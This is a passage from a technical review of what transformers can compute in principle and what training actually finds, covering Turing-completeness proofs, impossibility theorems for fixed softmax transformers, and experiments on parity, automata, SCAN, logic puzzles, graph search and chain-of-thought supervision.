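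The table compares these proofs with the one in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025), which uses softmax in a network of constant size but multiplies the attention scores by log n. The number of steps the Turing machine takes is t, and the entries leave out constant factors.

| Proof | Attention | Bits per number | What changes for longer runs | Tokens written |
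|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | Hard | Unlimited | Precision, size of position codes | t |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Hard | log t | Precision | t, plus the answer |
| Li and Wang | Hard | Constant | Position code | Up to t times the memory used |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Softmax | log log t | Depth and width | t, plus the input length |
| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax, scores multiplied by log n | t | Precision, multiplier | Exponential in t |

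### The case against a single fixed transformer

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, asking whether one transformer, with fixed weights and ordinary softmax, can give the same answers as a Turing machine on inputs of every length. Its chain of thought can be any length and doesn't have to follow the machine's steps. They proved that under certain conditions the transformer can't do this, even with unlimited precision.

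The vocabulary is finite, the model's weights are fixed, and the position encoding only rotates vectors, so every attention score lies between −S and S for some fixed number S. When softmax computes the attention weight that position j gives to one token, the numerator is at most e^S, and the denominator is a sum of j terms, each at least e^(−S). So no token gets an attention weight above e^(2S)/j, and this limit shrinks as the text gets longer.

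Now change one token, anywhere but at the end. After the first layer, the effect on a later position j is at most proportional to 1/j. In the second layer, position j also picks up the small changes at all the positions between, and these add up to about

(1/j)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/j) ≈ (ln j)/j

Each further layer can contribute another factor of ln j. With L layers and n tokens, the output scores therefore change by at most

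C·(ln n)^(L−1)/n

where C depends on the network but not on the input. If C is 1 and there are three layers, this is about 0.05 at a thousand tokens and 0.0002 at a million. Qiao and colleagues also built a network whose scores change by this much, up to a constant factor, so no better bound holds for all transformers.

This is a problem for expressions such as (((0+0)+0)+1) and (((0+0)+0)\*1), which differ in one symbol, although the first equals 1 and the second equals 0. Adding zeros and brackets can make both arbitrarily long. A transformer that gets both right must at some point write a different token for each. Until then, everything it has read and written is the same in both cases except for that one symbol. If the network always picks its next token by some minimum margin c, at least one score must differ by more than c/2 between the two cases. The bound rules that out for long enough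 expressions. A chain of thought doesn't help, because the same argument applies to the first token at which the two chains differ.

The theorem covers any Turing machine with infinitely many inputs where changing a few symbols changes the answer. "A few" can mean up to a constant times n^α, for some α below 1. Parity is an easy case, because flipping any one symbol changes the answer.

### Does training have zero chance of success?

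A transformer could escape this theorem by choosing its tokens with smaller and smaller margins. Qiao and colleagues have a second theorem for that case, about networks that come out of a randomised training procedure. It has three conditions:

1. The Turing machine is one of those that the margin theorem covers.
2. The probability distribution over the trained weights is absolutely continuous, which means that any set of weights with zero volume has zero probability.
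3. For inputs of length n, the network may use at most f(n) different chains of thought, where f(n)·(ln n)^((L−1)/2)/√(n^(1−α)) goes to zero as n grows. Ignoring logarithms, f(n) has to grow more slowly than the square root of n^(1−α).

Under these conditions, the probability that training produces a network that is right on every input is zero. The proof holds all the weights fixed except the output biases, which are constants added to each token's score. The network gets both expressions in a pair right only if the difference between two of these biases falls within a certain interval, which narrows as the expressions get longer. If there is only one permitted way to write out the arithmetic, at most one value of the difference works for all lengths, and a random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of hitting it. The third condition limits the number of permitted chains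 of thought because more chains would mean more intervals in which the difference could fall.

Qiao and colleagues call the first two conditions "clearly reasonable", but the second doesn't involve data or gradient descent. Untrained weights drawn from a bell curve would also satisfy it. So the theorem is about how small a part of the space of possible weights the exact solutions occupy, if any exist, and it doesn't compare training methods. Under the theorem, a network that is right on every input up to a billion tokens but wrong on a longer one also counts as a failure.

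Real computers store weights with a limited number of digits, so there are only finitely many settings and each can have a positive probability. Qiao and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't apply there, and they prove a separate one for finite precision. The sums 0+1, 0+1+1, 0+1+1+1 and so on all have different answers, but past some length the network gives the same answer for two of them. This happens because rounding makes the position codes eventually repeat. With enough identical tokens, the sum in the softmax also overflows, and in their model of rounding the head's attention weights all become zero. The result holds for every setting of the network's weights, whether chosen by hand or learned in training.

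### Do the proofs contradict each other?

They don't, because every positive proof in the table breaks at least one of the conditions behind the negative ones.

The proofs by Pérez and colleagues and by Merrill and Sabharwal use hard attention, which can give a single token all the weight at any length, so the limit of e^(2S)/j doesn't apply. They also let the precision grow, so the finite-precision theorem doesn't apply either. Li and Wang use hard attention with constant precision, but they change the position code for longer inputs. Brösamle and Eckstein use softmax and build a larger network for each higher limit on the running time.

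Jiang and colleagues avoid the bound by multiplying the scores by log n. The limit on a token's weight then becomes n^(2S)/n, which does not restrict the weight once S is 1/2 or more. Giannou and colleagues' SUBLEQ machine similarly uses a softmax multiplier, log(n³/ε), that grows with the number of columns.

Researchers disagree somewhat over what counts as one model. Qiao and colleagues list Pérez and colleagues among the papers that construct a different transformer for each maximum input length. That description fits Brösamle and Eckstein's construction, but Pérez and colleagues state their theorem for one transformer per Turing machine, whose size doesn't depend on the input, though the number of digits of precision grows. Their construction is a family of models if the number of digits counts as part of the model, and a single model otherwise.

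Of these settings, the finite-precision theorem's is closest to the language models people use, which have fixed weights, rounded numbers and softmax. But those models also have a maximum context length, so they aren't Turing-complete in the strict sense, just as a laptop isn't because its memory is finite. For unlimited precision, Qiao and colleagues leave open whether a single softmax transformer could be Turing-complete without their conditions on margins and training.

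They also prove that a fixed, finite-precision transformer becomes Turing-complete as part of a larger system, in which ordinary software keeps the tape in an external memory that can grow without limit. In each cycle the transformer first reads the whole memory, but only to check for a symbol that marks the halting state. If the symbol isn't there, the software cuts out the few symbols around the head, the transformer writes a replacement, and the software pastes it back. The calls that carry out the machine's steps therefore have short inputs, however long the tape gets.

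### What an impossibility proof rules out

Training can't find weights that don't exist, so in this respect we learn more about training from negative results than from positive ones. But "fails to compute the function" only means the network is wrong on at least one input, and it could still be right on nearly all the inputs anyone will ever give it.

Most of these results are also about what happens as inputs keep getting longer. At any fixed length there are finitely many inputs, and a large enough network can store all the answers in a table. Often there is a much more efficient method. To track the five objects in a single pass, a network can combine the rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand rearrangements take ten rounds and a million take twenty. Brösamle and Eckstein prove that this works for every regular language, with a depth that grows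 as the logarithm of the maximum length. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, the TC⁰ bound implies that a network with a fixed number of layers must fail at some length, but a few dozen layers could in principle be enough for a very long list.

The bound on the effect of one token is even looser for deep networks. Suppose C is 1 and the network has 96 layers, like GPT-3. For inputs of more than a few tokens, (ln n)^95/n stays above 1 until the input is longer than 10²⁶⁴ tokens. So at any length that could exist, the bound allows one token to change the output completely.

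The results also differ in how certain they are. A single pass provably stays within TC⁰. The conclusion that it therefore can't track five objects, or solve every problem in P, depends on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. Qiao and colleagues' theorems don't need any such conjecture, but they depend on how one defines the transformer. The ones about unlimited precision no longer apply if the scores are multiplied by log n.

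These theorems are therefore hard to test on trained models. Qiao and colleagues gave three language models 1,300 arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 30 operators. One of them, GLM4.5-air, got 72.9% right when it answered in a single response, and 83.4% when a loop stored the expression outside the model and gave it one operation at a time. On expressions with 30 operators, the loop raised accuracy by 35 percentage points. This is decent evidence that breaking up a long calculation helps, but weak evidence for the theorems, because an expression with 30 operators is far too short for the bound to matter, so the model must have made its mistakes for some other reason.

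## Does training find a solution that is known to exist?

When a construction shows that suitable weights exist, a trained network of the same design can fail only because training did not find them, so researchers can test learnability separately from whether a solution exists. In the experiments below, training nearly always found weights that gave correct answers on inputs like the training examples, but on other inputs, where the constructed weights still give correct answers, the trained weights often did no better than guessing.

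### Shallow solutions that training does find

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, trained small transformers to simulate 19 finite automata. These are machines with a fixed set of states and no tape, like the one that tracked five objects in the previous section. Each transformer read 100 symbols and had to give the automaton's state after each one. It had at most 16 layers, too few to process one symbol per layer, so it needed what they call a shortcut, a solution whose depth grows more slowly than the input's length.

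"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that the pairwise method for the five objects gives a shortcut for every finite automaton. For many automata, the depth doesn't have to grow with the length of the input. These automata break down into counters that wrap around, like the one for parity, and memory cells that a symbol can reset. A transformer can run each of these parts in one layer.

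One of the automata describes a walker in a corridor who moves one square left or right unless a wall blocks the move. Adding up all the moves can give the wrong square, because blocked moves don't count. But a network can find the walker's last visit to either end of the corridor and add up only the moves since then.

For each of the 19 automata, including the one for the five-object task, training produced a network that was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same length. Memorising can't explain this, because the networks were trained on at most a million sequences, out of at least 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences.

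But the 99% is for the best of 20 training runs, and training was unstable, so accuracy sometimes fell after rising. The training data also made the task much easier by giving the correct state after every symbol. When Liu and colleagues hid most of the states in the five-object task, transformers could fail to find a good solution, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, still found one.

In a network trained on the corridor task, Liu and colleagues found attention heads that picked out the walker's last visit to each end. But they could interpret only a few simple models, and they don't claim that the trained networks work in the same way as their constructions.

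### Parity beyond the training range

For parity, the shortcut is the counting procedure. In Liu and colleagues' training data, each of the 100 symbols was equally likely to be 0 or 1, so nearly every string had between 35 and 65 ones. Their transformers became less accurate when the proportion of ones changed, and did badly on longer strings and on counts they hadn't seen in training. The LSTM stayed perfect when either the proportion of ones or the length changed. So did transformers that learned to write down the state after each symbol, with their attention weighted towards recent tokens.

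Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), in *ALTA*, could compare trained transformers with a compiled one that is correct at every input length. They wrote three parity programs, two of which use the flipping procedure and process one position per layer. One of these two finds the previous symbol by its absolute position (position 5 for symbol 6), and the other by its relative position (one place to the left).

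The third program counts the 1s in the string. Its attention head gives equal weight to a start marker and to every 1, and averages a value that is 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else. If the string has two 1s, the head outputs 1/3. The feed-forward layer takes the reciprocal to get 3, subtracts 1 to get the count, and looks up the remainder after dividing by 2.

Shaw and colleagues then worked out the minimal version of each program, which keeps only the parts needed for strings of up to 20 symbols. The minimal counting program has no table entries for counts above 20, and the minimal flipping program with absolute positions has no codes for positions past 20. The minimal flipping program with relative positions still works at every length. It has 7 rules, compared with 31 for the minimal counting program.

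Shaw and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 20 symbols in two ways. In trace supervision, the network learns from a known program's intermediate states as well as its final answers. They trained only the feed-forward layers this way and compiled everything else, so the attention heads were correct from the start. In end-to-end training, the network gets only inputs and final answers. They trained eight complete transformers this way, with 8 or 40 layers, relative or absolute positions, and weights that were either shared across layers or different in each.

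| Training | Up to 20 symbols | 21 to 40 symbols | More than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of flipping, relative positions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Traces of flipping, absolute positions | 100% | 52% | 51% |
| Traces of counting | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| End to end, relative positions (4 models) | 100% | 54–65% | 48–52% |
| End to end, absolute positions (4 models) | 100% | 49–52% | 50–52% |

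With traces, the networks failed in the same places as the minimal programs, and the flipping program with relative positions was learnable. End-to-end training never found a solution that works at all lengths. The models with relative positions did better than chance on longer strings only because some of those strings had no more ones than the training strings. Once the count of ones went a little above 20, these models gave the same answer to every string, a failure that a table of remainders stopping at 20 could easily produce.

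The 8-layer models were too shallow to run the flipping program even on the longest training strings, which need 19 layers. The 40-layer models had enough layers but did no better. So training didn't find the flipping program, even though it has fewer rules.

Shaw and colleagues conclude that all eight models behave like the counting program. This conclusion is less convincing for the four with absolute positions, which scored at chance on longer strings. The minimal flipping program with absolute positions would do the same, and position codes not seen in training could break either method.

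### When the training data cover every rule

In the parity experiments, training gave the networks no information about counts above 20. The results are harder to explain away on SCAN, a set of tasks in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions such as JUMP JUMP. Shaw and colleagues compiled a program that parses each command into a tree and goes through the tree to write out the actions. It scores 100% on the whole dataset.

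The minimal version of this program also scores 100% on the hardest test sets, which contain either longer examples or new combinations of familiar parts. The training examples therefore use every rule the program needs for the test.

The program uses up to 512 layers on the longest examples, so Shaw and colleagues trained transformers with up to 256 encoder layers and 256 decoder layers. Every model, even those with two layers, fitted the training examples, but none scored above 13% on the test sets. Extra depth didn't help. On the test of longer examples, models with shared weights and relative positions scored 11% with two layers and 5% with 256.

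However, the compiled network is an encoder with 13 attention heads, while the trained networks had an encoder, a decoder and eight heads. The compiled program therefore shows that a similar transformer can solve SCAN, which is slightly weaker than showing that the trained networks' architecture can.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, came closer to a like-for-like test by constructing one set of weights and training another for the same architecture, the 12-layer language model BERT-base. The logic puzzles in the task contain facts such as "Alice is smart", rules such as "if smart and cautious, then sad", and a question about whether some adjective must be true of Alice. Each puzzle has 5 to 30 adjectives and up to 120 rules, and takes at most six steps of reasoning to answer.

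The first layer of the built network parses the puzzle, and each later layer carries out one step of reasoning. For each condition of a rule, an attention head checks whether the network has already proved it. The head returns a number between 0.8 and 1 if so, and between 0 and 0.2 if not. Every rule has three conditions, because the construction fills up shorter rules with dummy conditions that are always true. If S is the sum of the three numbers, the feed-forward layer computes

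10 · [ReLU(S − 2.3) − ReLU(S − 2.4)]

When all three conditions hold, S is at least 2.4 and the result is 1, so the rule's conclusion counts as proved. If any condition fails, S is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. The built network solved every puzzle that needed ten steps or fewer.

For training, Zhang and colleagues generated puzzles in two ways. The rules-first method draws facts and rules at random, then computes what follows from them. The labels-first method randomly assigns true or false to each adjective, then draws facts and rules that agree with those labels. Both methods can produce any puzzle in the task, so a network that had learned to reason would do well on puzzles from either one.

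BERT did well only on puzzles generated the same way as its training puzzles. After rules-first training, it scored 95.5% on six-step rules-first puzzles and 57.3% on six-step labels-first ones. After labels-first training, it scored at least 99% on labels-first puzzles at every depth, but only 66.9% on rules-first puzzles that needed a single step. Training on both kinds gave high scores on both. But when Zhang and colleagues changed the labels-first method so that puzzles had more alternative proofs, accuracy on six-step puzzles fell to 55.2%.

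### What BERT learned from the puzzles

Adding a rule to a puzzle can make more conclusions provable but never fewer, so the answer is more likely to be "true" in puzzles with more rules. A network can therefore use the number of rules to guess the answer without reasoning. In the rules-first data, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of puzzles with 80.

Zhang and colleagues made a balanced version of the rules-first data in which the number of rules, up to 80, no longer helped predict the answer. On six-step puzzles, the model trained on the original data scored 95.5% on the original data and 88.3% on the balanced data. They write that only reliance on the number of rules can explain this drop. But a model trained on the balanced data also did worse on balanced puzzles (94.4%) than on the originals (97.0%). The balanced puzzles therefore seem to be somewhat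 harder, and reliance on the number of rules probably accounts for about five of the seven points.

Training on the balanced data also raised accuracy on six-step labels-first puzzles from 57.3% to 68.1%. This is good evidence that the statistical hint was lowering accuracy, but most of the failure remains unexplained. Zhang and colleagues argue that many other hints have a similar effect and that removing them all isn't feasible. For example, among rules-first puzzles with 15 facts, 58 rules and a certain average rule length, 99.1% have the answer "true". Balancing that one combination would require generating at least 55 times as many puzzles.

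### Breadth-first and depth-first search

Saldyt and Kambhampati looked for similar gaps in graph neural networks, which aren't transformers but also use attention. Two of their tasks were breadth-first search and depth-first search, which are ways of exploring a graph. Breadth-first search visits all the neighbours of the starting point, then all of their neighbours, and so on. Depth-first search follows one path until it can go no further, then goes back to the last point with an unvisited neighbour.

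The networks scored about 99% on both tasks when the graphs were the same size as in training. On graphs of other sizes, they averaged 94.8% on breadth-first search and 11.8% on depth-first search, where the best run reached 21.0%.

The depth-first traces in the training data are longer and more complicated than the breadth-first ones, which could have explained the gap. To test this, Saldyt and Kambhampati lengthened the breadth-first traces by adding one neighbour at a time, and average accuracy was still 92.9%. They also cut the depth-first traces down to the kinds of information in the breadth-first ones, and accuracy stayed at 11.7%. Without any traces, accuracy was 98.7% for breadth-first search and 16.5% for depth-first search.

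These controls make it unlikely that the traces caused the gap. But the biggest failure was on depth-first search. Saldyt and Kambhampati compiled weights for breadth-first search and the Bellman-Ford shortest-path algorithm, but not for depth-first search, so they hadn't shown that a solution to that task exists in this kind of network.

Saldyt and Kambhampati's smallest networks are a better test of whether training finds a known solution. About 500 weights are enough for a compiled version of breadth-first search or Bellman-Ford. They trained networks of this size from 1,024 random starting points. For breadth-first search, the average was 81.6% and the best run reached 99.6%. For Bellman-Ford, the average was 39.0% and the best run reached 59.1%. Changing the architecture to give the algorithm a natural place to add up distances raised the Bellman-Ford average to 74.4% and the best run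 to 88.8%, still well short of the compiled algorithm's 100%.

### Accurate networks that don't follow the algorithm

Graph networks could reach high accuracy without learning the intended algorithm. Saldyt and Kambhampati measured how faithfully networks followed an algorithm by checking whether they could predict its intermediate states and whether their attention selected the same edges. At best, networks trained on breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford roughly matched the algorithms in the early steps and then diverged, even when their final answers were good. Accuracy and faithfulness were not strongly related across the trained networks.

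Neither measure is conclusive. A network might track which nodes it has visited but fail to put this into the trace's format, as Saldyt and Kambhampati acknowledge. Its attention might also differ from the compiled version's because it carries out the same algorithm in another way. Still, the results give no reason to think that accurate networks had learned the compiled algorithm, and some reason to doubt it.

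### Starting from the correct weights

Saldyt and Kambhampati began training from a correct solution rather than a random start. Their compiled graph networks had perfect accuracy at first, but after further training, accuracy averaged about 81% for one algorithm and 82% for the other. The results varied a lot with the order of the training examples. The standard deviations were about 15 percentage points, and one run was still at 100%.

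They also measured how much the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, changes when the weights move slightly. It hardly changes around the learned solution for breadth-first search. The compiled solution has no such flat region around it, so random variation between batches of examples can more easily push the weights away from it.

Saldyt and Kambhampati write that Zhang and colleagues also saw further training move the built weights in BERT away from the correct solution. This second-hand account is weak evidence about BERT, because Zhang and colleagues' 2022 paper doesn't report such an experiment.

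A theorem by Shaw and colleagues gives conditions under which training could settle at a compiled solution. It covers trace supervision of the feed-forward layers, with a small penalty on large weights. If the training data use every rule and every condition in a program, then slightly changing any single compiled weight increases the loss. Changing several weights at once might still reduce the loss, and the theorem doesn't show that training from a random start would reach the compiled solution.

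If no training example uses a rule, only the penalty affects its output weights, pulling them towards zero. Suppose someone compiled the counting program for parity with a table up to 40, then trained it in this way on strings of up to 20 symbols. Training would gradually erase the entries for counts above 20, and the loss would fall as it did so.

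## Why does training reach some solutions and miss others?

Shaw and colleagues' networks learned parity perfectly on strings of up to 20 symbols but did no better than chance on strings with more than 20 ones, even though weights exist that compute parity at every length. Researchers have proposed several explanations. Perhaps only a tiny, fragile set of weights can compute parity. Other functions may fit the training data just as well, or the gradient, which training uses to adjust each weight, may contain almost no information about the right solution.

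### Sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function on a string is the number of single symbols whose change would change the output. Its average sensitivity is the mean over all 2ᴺ strings of N bits:

as(f) = (1/2ᴺ) Σₓ s(x, f)

There are 16 strings of four bits. Changing any bit changes the parity, so every string has sensitivity 4 and the average is 4. AND outputs 1 only for 1111. That string has sensitivity 4, the four strings with a single 0 have sensitivity 1, and the other eleven have sensitivity 0. The total is 8, so the average sensitivity of AND is 8/16, or 0.5.

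| Function of four bits | Output is 1 if | Average sensitivity | Strings with sensitivity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | the number of ones is even | 4 | 0 |
| Majority | there are more ones than zeros | 1.5 | 6 |
| First | the first bit is 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | all bits are 1 | 0.5 | 11 |

In *Why Are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), Hahn and Rofin proved that transformers whose output depends on many parts of a long input sit at isolated points in the space of weights. This is because changing one of N symbols moves an attention average by only about 1/N, so the network has to magnify that difference about N times to give the opposite answer. Qiao and colleagues' margin theorem rests on the same reason.

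Layer normalisation can do this. It subtracts the mean from a vector and divides the result by the vector's standard deviation. If the numbers in the vector are almost equal, the standard deviation is close to zero, and the division makes tiny differences large. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, adapt a bound from Hahn and Rofin that makes this exact. If x and x′ differ in one symbol before the end, the vector at the last position changes by at most

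C · β(x) · β(x′) / N

where C is a constant and β multiplies together the largest magnification in each layer (plus 1). For parity, β(x)·β(x′) has to grow in proportion to N for every string.

So the weights have to produce vectors whose numbers are almost exactly equal. Adding a little random noise to a layer's biases makes the numbers less equal, because the noise would have to be nearly the same in every coordinate to preserve the balance. The magnification then drops, the network stops responding to single symbols, and the loss jumps. Theorists call such a solution a sharp minimum. Longer strings need more magnification, which makes the minimum sharper. Saldyt and Kambhampati's compiled graph networks had a similar problem.

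In practice, software adds a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which limits the magnification. Kövér and colleagues prove that, with ε added, no transformer of this kind can compute a non-constant function at every length with a fixed margin. The result resembles Qiao and colleagues' margin theorem and is just as loose at realistic lengths. With two layers and ε = 10⁻⁵, a common setting, β(x)·β(x′) can be as large as 10¹⁰, so the bound has no effect until N reaches about C × 10¹⁰.

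### How much of the weight space computes parity?

Average sensitivity doesn't sort functions very well. Majority's average grows like √N, yet transformers learn it reliably. Kövér and colleagues therefore look at the whole distribution of sensitivities, and in particular at the strings with sensitivity 0. They set ε to zero, which allows unlimited magnification, and draw the weights at random. Their main theorem says that, with probability 1, the network has at least

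N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

strings with sensitivity 0 once N is large enough, where D is the number of coordinates in each vector and L is the number of layers.

The proof shows that the weights that cause trouble are rare. A layer magnifies strongly only if the vector's D coordinates are almost equal, which requires D − 1 independent differences between them to all be tiny. If each difference is tiny with probability p, all of them are tiny with probability about p^(D−1), which is small enough that the sum over every position in the string is also small. So for nearly all weights, flipping a symbol in a given long string changes almost nothing.

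Parity and the function that outputs the first bit have no strings with sensitivity 0, so the weights that compute either one at all lengths have zero volume. Majority has exponentially many such strings, and the theorem doesn't rule out positive volume for its weights. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that this volume is positive, but they haven't proved it.

This bias toward low-sensitivity functions is stronger than their frequency among all functions would explain. A function chosen by tossing a coin for every string has about a 63% chance of having at least one string with sensitivity 0, when the strings are long. For a random transformer, the chance is 100%. In experiments with four ways of drawing the starting weights, the sensitivities were even more concentrated near zero than the theorem requires, and they stayed low after training. Networks trained on parity didn't reach the right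 distribution of sensitivities.

But the same networks learned the first-bit function reliably at moderate lengths, although the theorem covers it too. The theorem applies only when the length N is large enough. For a network with GPT-3's dimensions (D = 12,288, L = 96), the exponent is about 59, and N⁵⁹ is more than the total number of strings until N passes 530, so the theorem can't apply before that and may not apply until N is much larger. Also, the volume is zero only for the set of weights that work at every length. At one fixed length, if some weights give the right answers by a margin, slightly different weights do too.

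The word "unlearnable" in the paper's abstract is therefore too strong. Like Qiao and colleagues' zero-probability theorem, this theorem doesn't involve gradient descent. Kövér and colleagues connect it to training through Bayesian reasoning, in which no amount of data can give positive probability to a set of weights that started with none. They acknowledge that training isn't exactly Bayesian inference. The theorem gives a good reason to expect trouble with long inputs, but it can't be used to determine the length at which the trouble starts.

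### When the data leave a weight undetermined

A network that fits parity on short strings may fail on longer ones because nothing in the data determined how it should handle them. Shaw and colleagues call a program minimal for a training set if removing any rule, or any condition from a rule, would change its output on some training example. They use this definition to work out when the data keep a compiled program's weights from changing during training.

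Their compiler turns each rule into one unit of a feed-forward layer. In the flipping program for parity, one rule changes a position's bit from 0 to 1. The rule applies when the position isn't finished, its bit is 0, the position to its left is finished, and that position's bit is 1. The unit adds 1 for each of these four conditions that holds, subtracts 3, and clips the result to between 0 and 1, so it outputs 1 only when all four hold. Its output weights then subtract 1 from the coordinate for "bit is 0" and add 1 to the coordinate for "bit is 1".

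The theorems use a loss that adds the total error in the layer's outputs to a penalty of α times the sum of the absolute weights, with α below 1. If the rule applies to at least one training example, moving one of its output weights by a small amount ε adds at least ε to the error and lowers the penalty by at most αε, so the loss goes up. In Shaw and colleagues' proof, a similar argument covers every other weight in the layer of a minimal program. If the rule never applies, only the penalty affects its output weights, as with the unused entries in the counting table.

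A second part of the theorem for non-minimal programs makes the same claim about a condition that the data never test, but its proof seems to contain a mistake. Take the rule "if x is 0 and y is 1, set x to 1", and training data in which x varies but y is always 1. The condition on y is unnecessary for these data, but shrinking its weight alone would push the unit's output below 1 whenever the rule applies, and the error would grow faster than the penalty fell. So the compiled weights are still optimal as long as only one weight moves at a time, contrary to the theorem. But training moves many weights at once. If the weight on y and the constant that the unit subtracts shrink together, the outputs on the training data stay the same and the penalty falls. The practical conclusion that training can drop a condition no example tests therefore still holds.

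Minimality shows whether the data would hold a given program's weights in place, not whether training will reach that program rather than another that fits equally well. For example, the minimal version of Shaw and colleagues' addition program for numbers of up to three digits can add numbers of any length, so small examples already use every rule. Transformers still tend to struggle with longer sums than they saw in training. SCAN had the same pattern. Shaw and colleagues suggest that the number of layers a program needs may matter more than its number of rules, which would explain why training on parity seemed to favour counting over flipping. This fits their results, but two tasks aren't much evidence for a general preference.

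### Too weak a signal to follow

Some functions are hard to learn even at short lengths and with unlimited data. One is the parity of a hidden subset, where the answer depends on, say, 10 of 100 bits and the network must learn which ones. There are about 17 trillion possible subsets. Knowing nine of the bits doesn't help predict the answer, because the tenth is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and so the answer is too. A network that has found part of the subset therefore does no better than one that has found none of it, and the gradient gives almost no information about which bits matter.

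Each example is a linear equation (mod 2) about which bits belong to the subset, and a little over 100 examples are usually enough to find the subset with ordinary algebra. Gradient descent instead relies on small changes that make the predictions slightly better on average.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, generalise this difficulty with a measure called the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input positions that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, give a usable amount of information about the answer, meaning an amount that shrinks no faster than an inverse polynomial in the input length n. They conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as n grows.

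For the parity of k hidden bits, the globality degree is k, as long as k is at most half of n. For parity over all the bits, the token counts already include the number of ones, and no particular position adds anything. The globality barrier therefore doesn't apply to full parity, even though it is the most sensitive function. This agrees with the experiments, in which networks learned full parity within the training range. On hidden-subset parity, training can fail to make any progress.

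In Abbe and colleagues' main test, the network has to determine whether two marked points in a graph are connected. It is given a list of edges that form either two separate rings of n points or one ring of 2n points. Any n − 1 edges look the same in both cases, because a ring of n points can be identified only from all n of its edges. The globality degree is therefore at least n. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once n reached 7, even with 512 fresh examples at each step. For models with 25 and 85 million parameters, the amount of training needed also rose steeply with n.

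On an easier version of the task, with 24 edges placed at random among 24 points, a transformer passed 80% accuracy after about 2,000 training steps, but Abbe and colleagues found evidence that it wasn't following paths. It could guess from how many edges each marked point had, since points with more edges are more likely to be connected to each other.

The proof of the barrier covers only a variant with three rings, under assumptions that include random starting weights, random position codes and attention in both directions. These assumptions matter because a transformer could probably learn the parity of the hidden bits if the position codes marked them. The general conjecture remains unproved, and it concerns models trained from scratch. A pretrained language model's weights may already contain most of the parts of a solution.

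### Writing out the steps

Suppose the training data for the 10-bit hidden parity also include the running parity after each relevant bit: y₁ = x₁, then y₂ = y₁ + x₂ (mod 2), and so on up to y₁₀. This is trace supervision, with the trace written as tokens. The network now gets a signal at once, because only one of the 100 bits matches y₁ every time. At each later step, a network that uses the previous parity has to find only one more bit out of 100. Training then involves ten searches through 100 candidates each, instead of one search through 17 trillion possible sets of ten bits.

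Each written step depends on only two earlier tokens, so the globality degree falls from k to 2. Each step also has a sensitivity of 2, however long the input is. Abbe and colleagues report that transformers learn parity easily from such data. The ring task also becomes easy, with a globality degree of 3, when the training text follows the edges from one marked point until it reaches the other or returns to the start.

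Whoever writes the intermediate steps in the training data must already know which bits matter, so much of the difficulty moves from training the model to writing the data. This is also true of the most general theorem of this kind. In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023), Malach proved that even linear next-token predictors can learn to approximate any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently, provided the training data contains the intermediate steps of the computation. Malach calls the number of steps a function needs its length complexity. Because a linear predictor is far simpler than a transformer, the result shows the value of the data more than the power of the network.

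Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, compared learning from full chains of thought with learning from questions and answers alone. They assume that the same rule generates every token of the chain, so the number of examples needed doesn't have to grow with the chain's length. They also describe a simple class of rules that can express any computation. An algorithm can learn these rules in reasonable time if it sees the chains. Chains that people write may not fit the assumption, because they don't necessarily follow a single fixed rule and may skip steps.

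Even perfect steps don't guarantee that a network learns the rule behind them. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on 24-point graphs in which the written path had 6 steps, then tested it on graphs of the same size that needed 12. It was perfect on the training lengths and failed on the longer ones. They fixed this by hiding every earlier state except the latest, and by renumbering the positions so that each step looked like the first. They call this an inductive scratchpad. With it, a network trained on parity for up to 30 bits could handle 50 to 55, and one trained to add 10-digit numbers could handle 18 digits. (These tasks also used random spaces in the input, so the masking isn't solely responsible.)

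### Extra tokens without steps

A chain of thought gives a network both more computation and more guidance. Researchers can separate the two by supplying extra tokens without telling the network what to put in them. Abbe and colleagues extended their three-ring theorem to this case, showing that the extra tokens don't help the network get past the barrier when training scores only the final answer. They conjecture that this holds in general.

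In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) replaced the chain of thought with meaningless filler, such as a row of dots. Dots carry no information from one step to the next, but each adds a position where the layers can compute something. Trained transformers used the filler to solve two algorithmic tasks that they couldn't solve when they had to answer immediately. So weights that use the extra computation exist, and training can reach them. But the networks learned to do this only with specific, dense supervision. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a language model trained on ordinary text would develop this sort of hidden computation.

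### What the 2026 theorems prove about training

Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, convert constructions into bounds on how many examples a network needs. They use C-RASP, a restricted version of RASP whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. If a small transformer can run such a program, a larger one can contain the small one, provided that some of its weights take the right values and others are zero. Let M be the number of weights that this fixes. If each weight has Q possible values, random weights contain the program with a probability of at least 1 in Qᴹ. To get an error below ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

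(M·log Q + 3·log(2/δ)) / ε

examples. M grows in proportion to the width of the larger network, not its square, so most of its weights are free to take any value.

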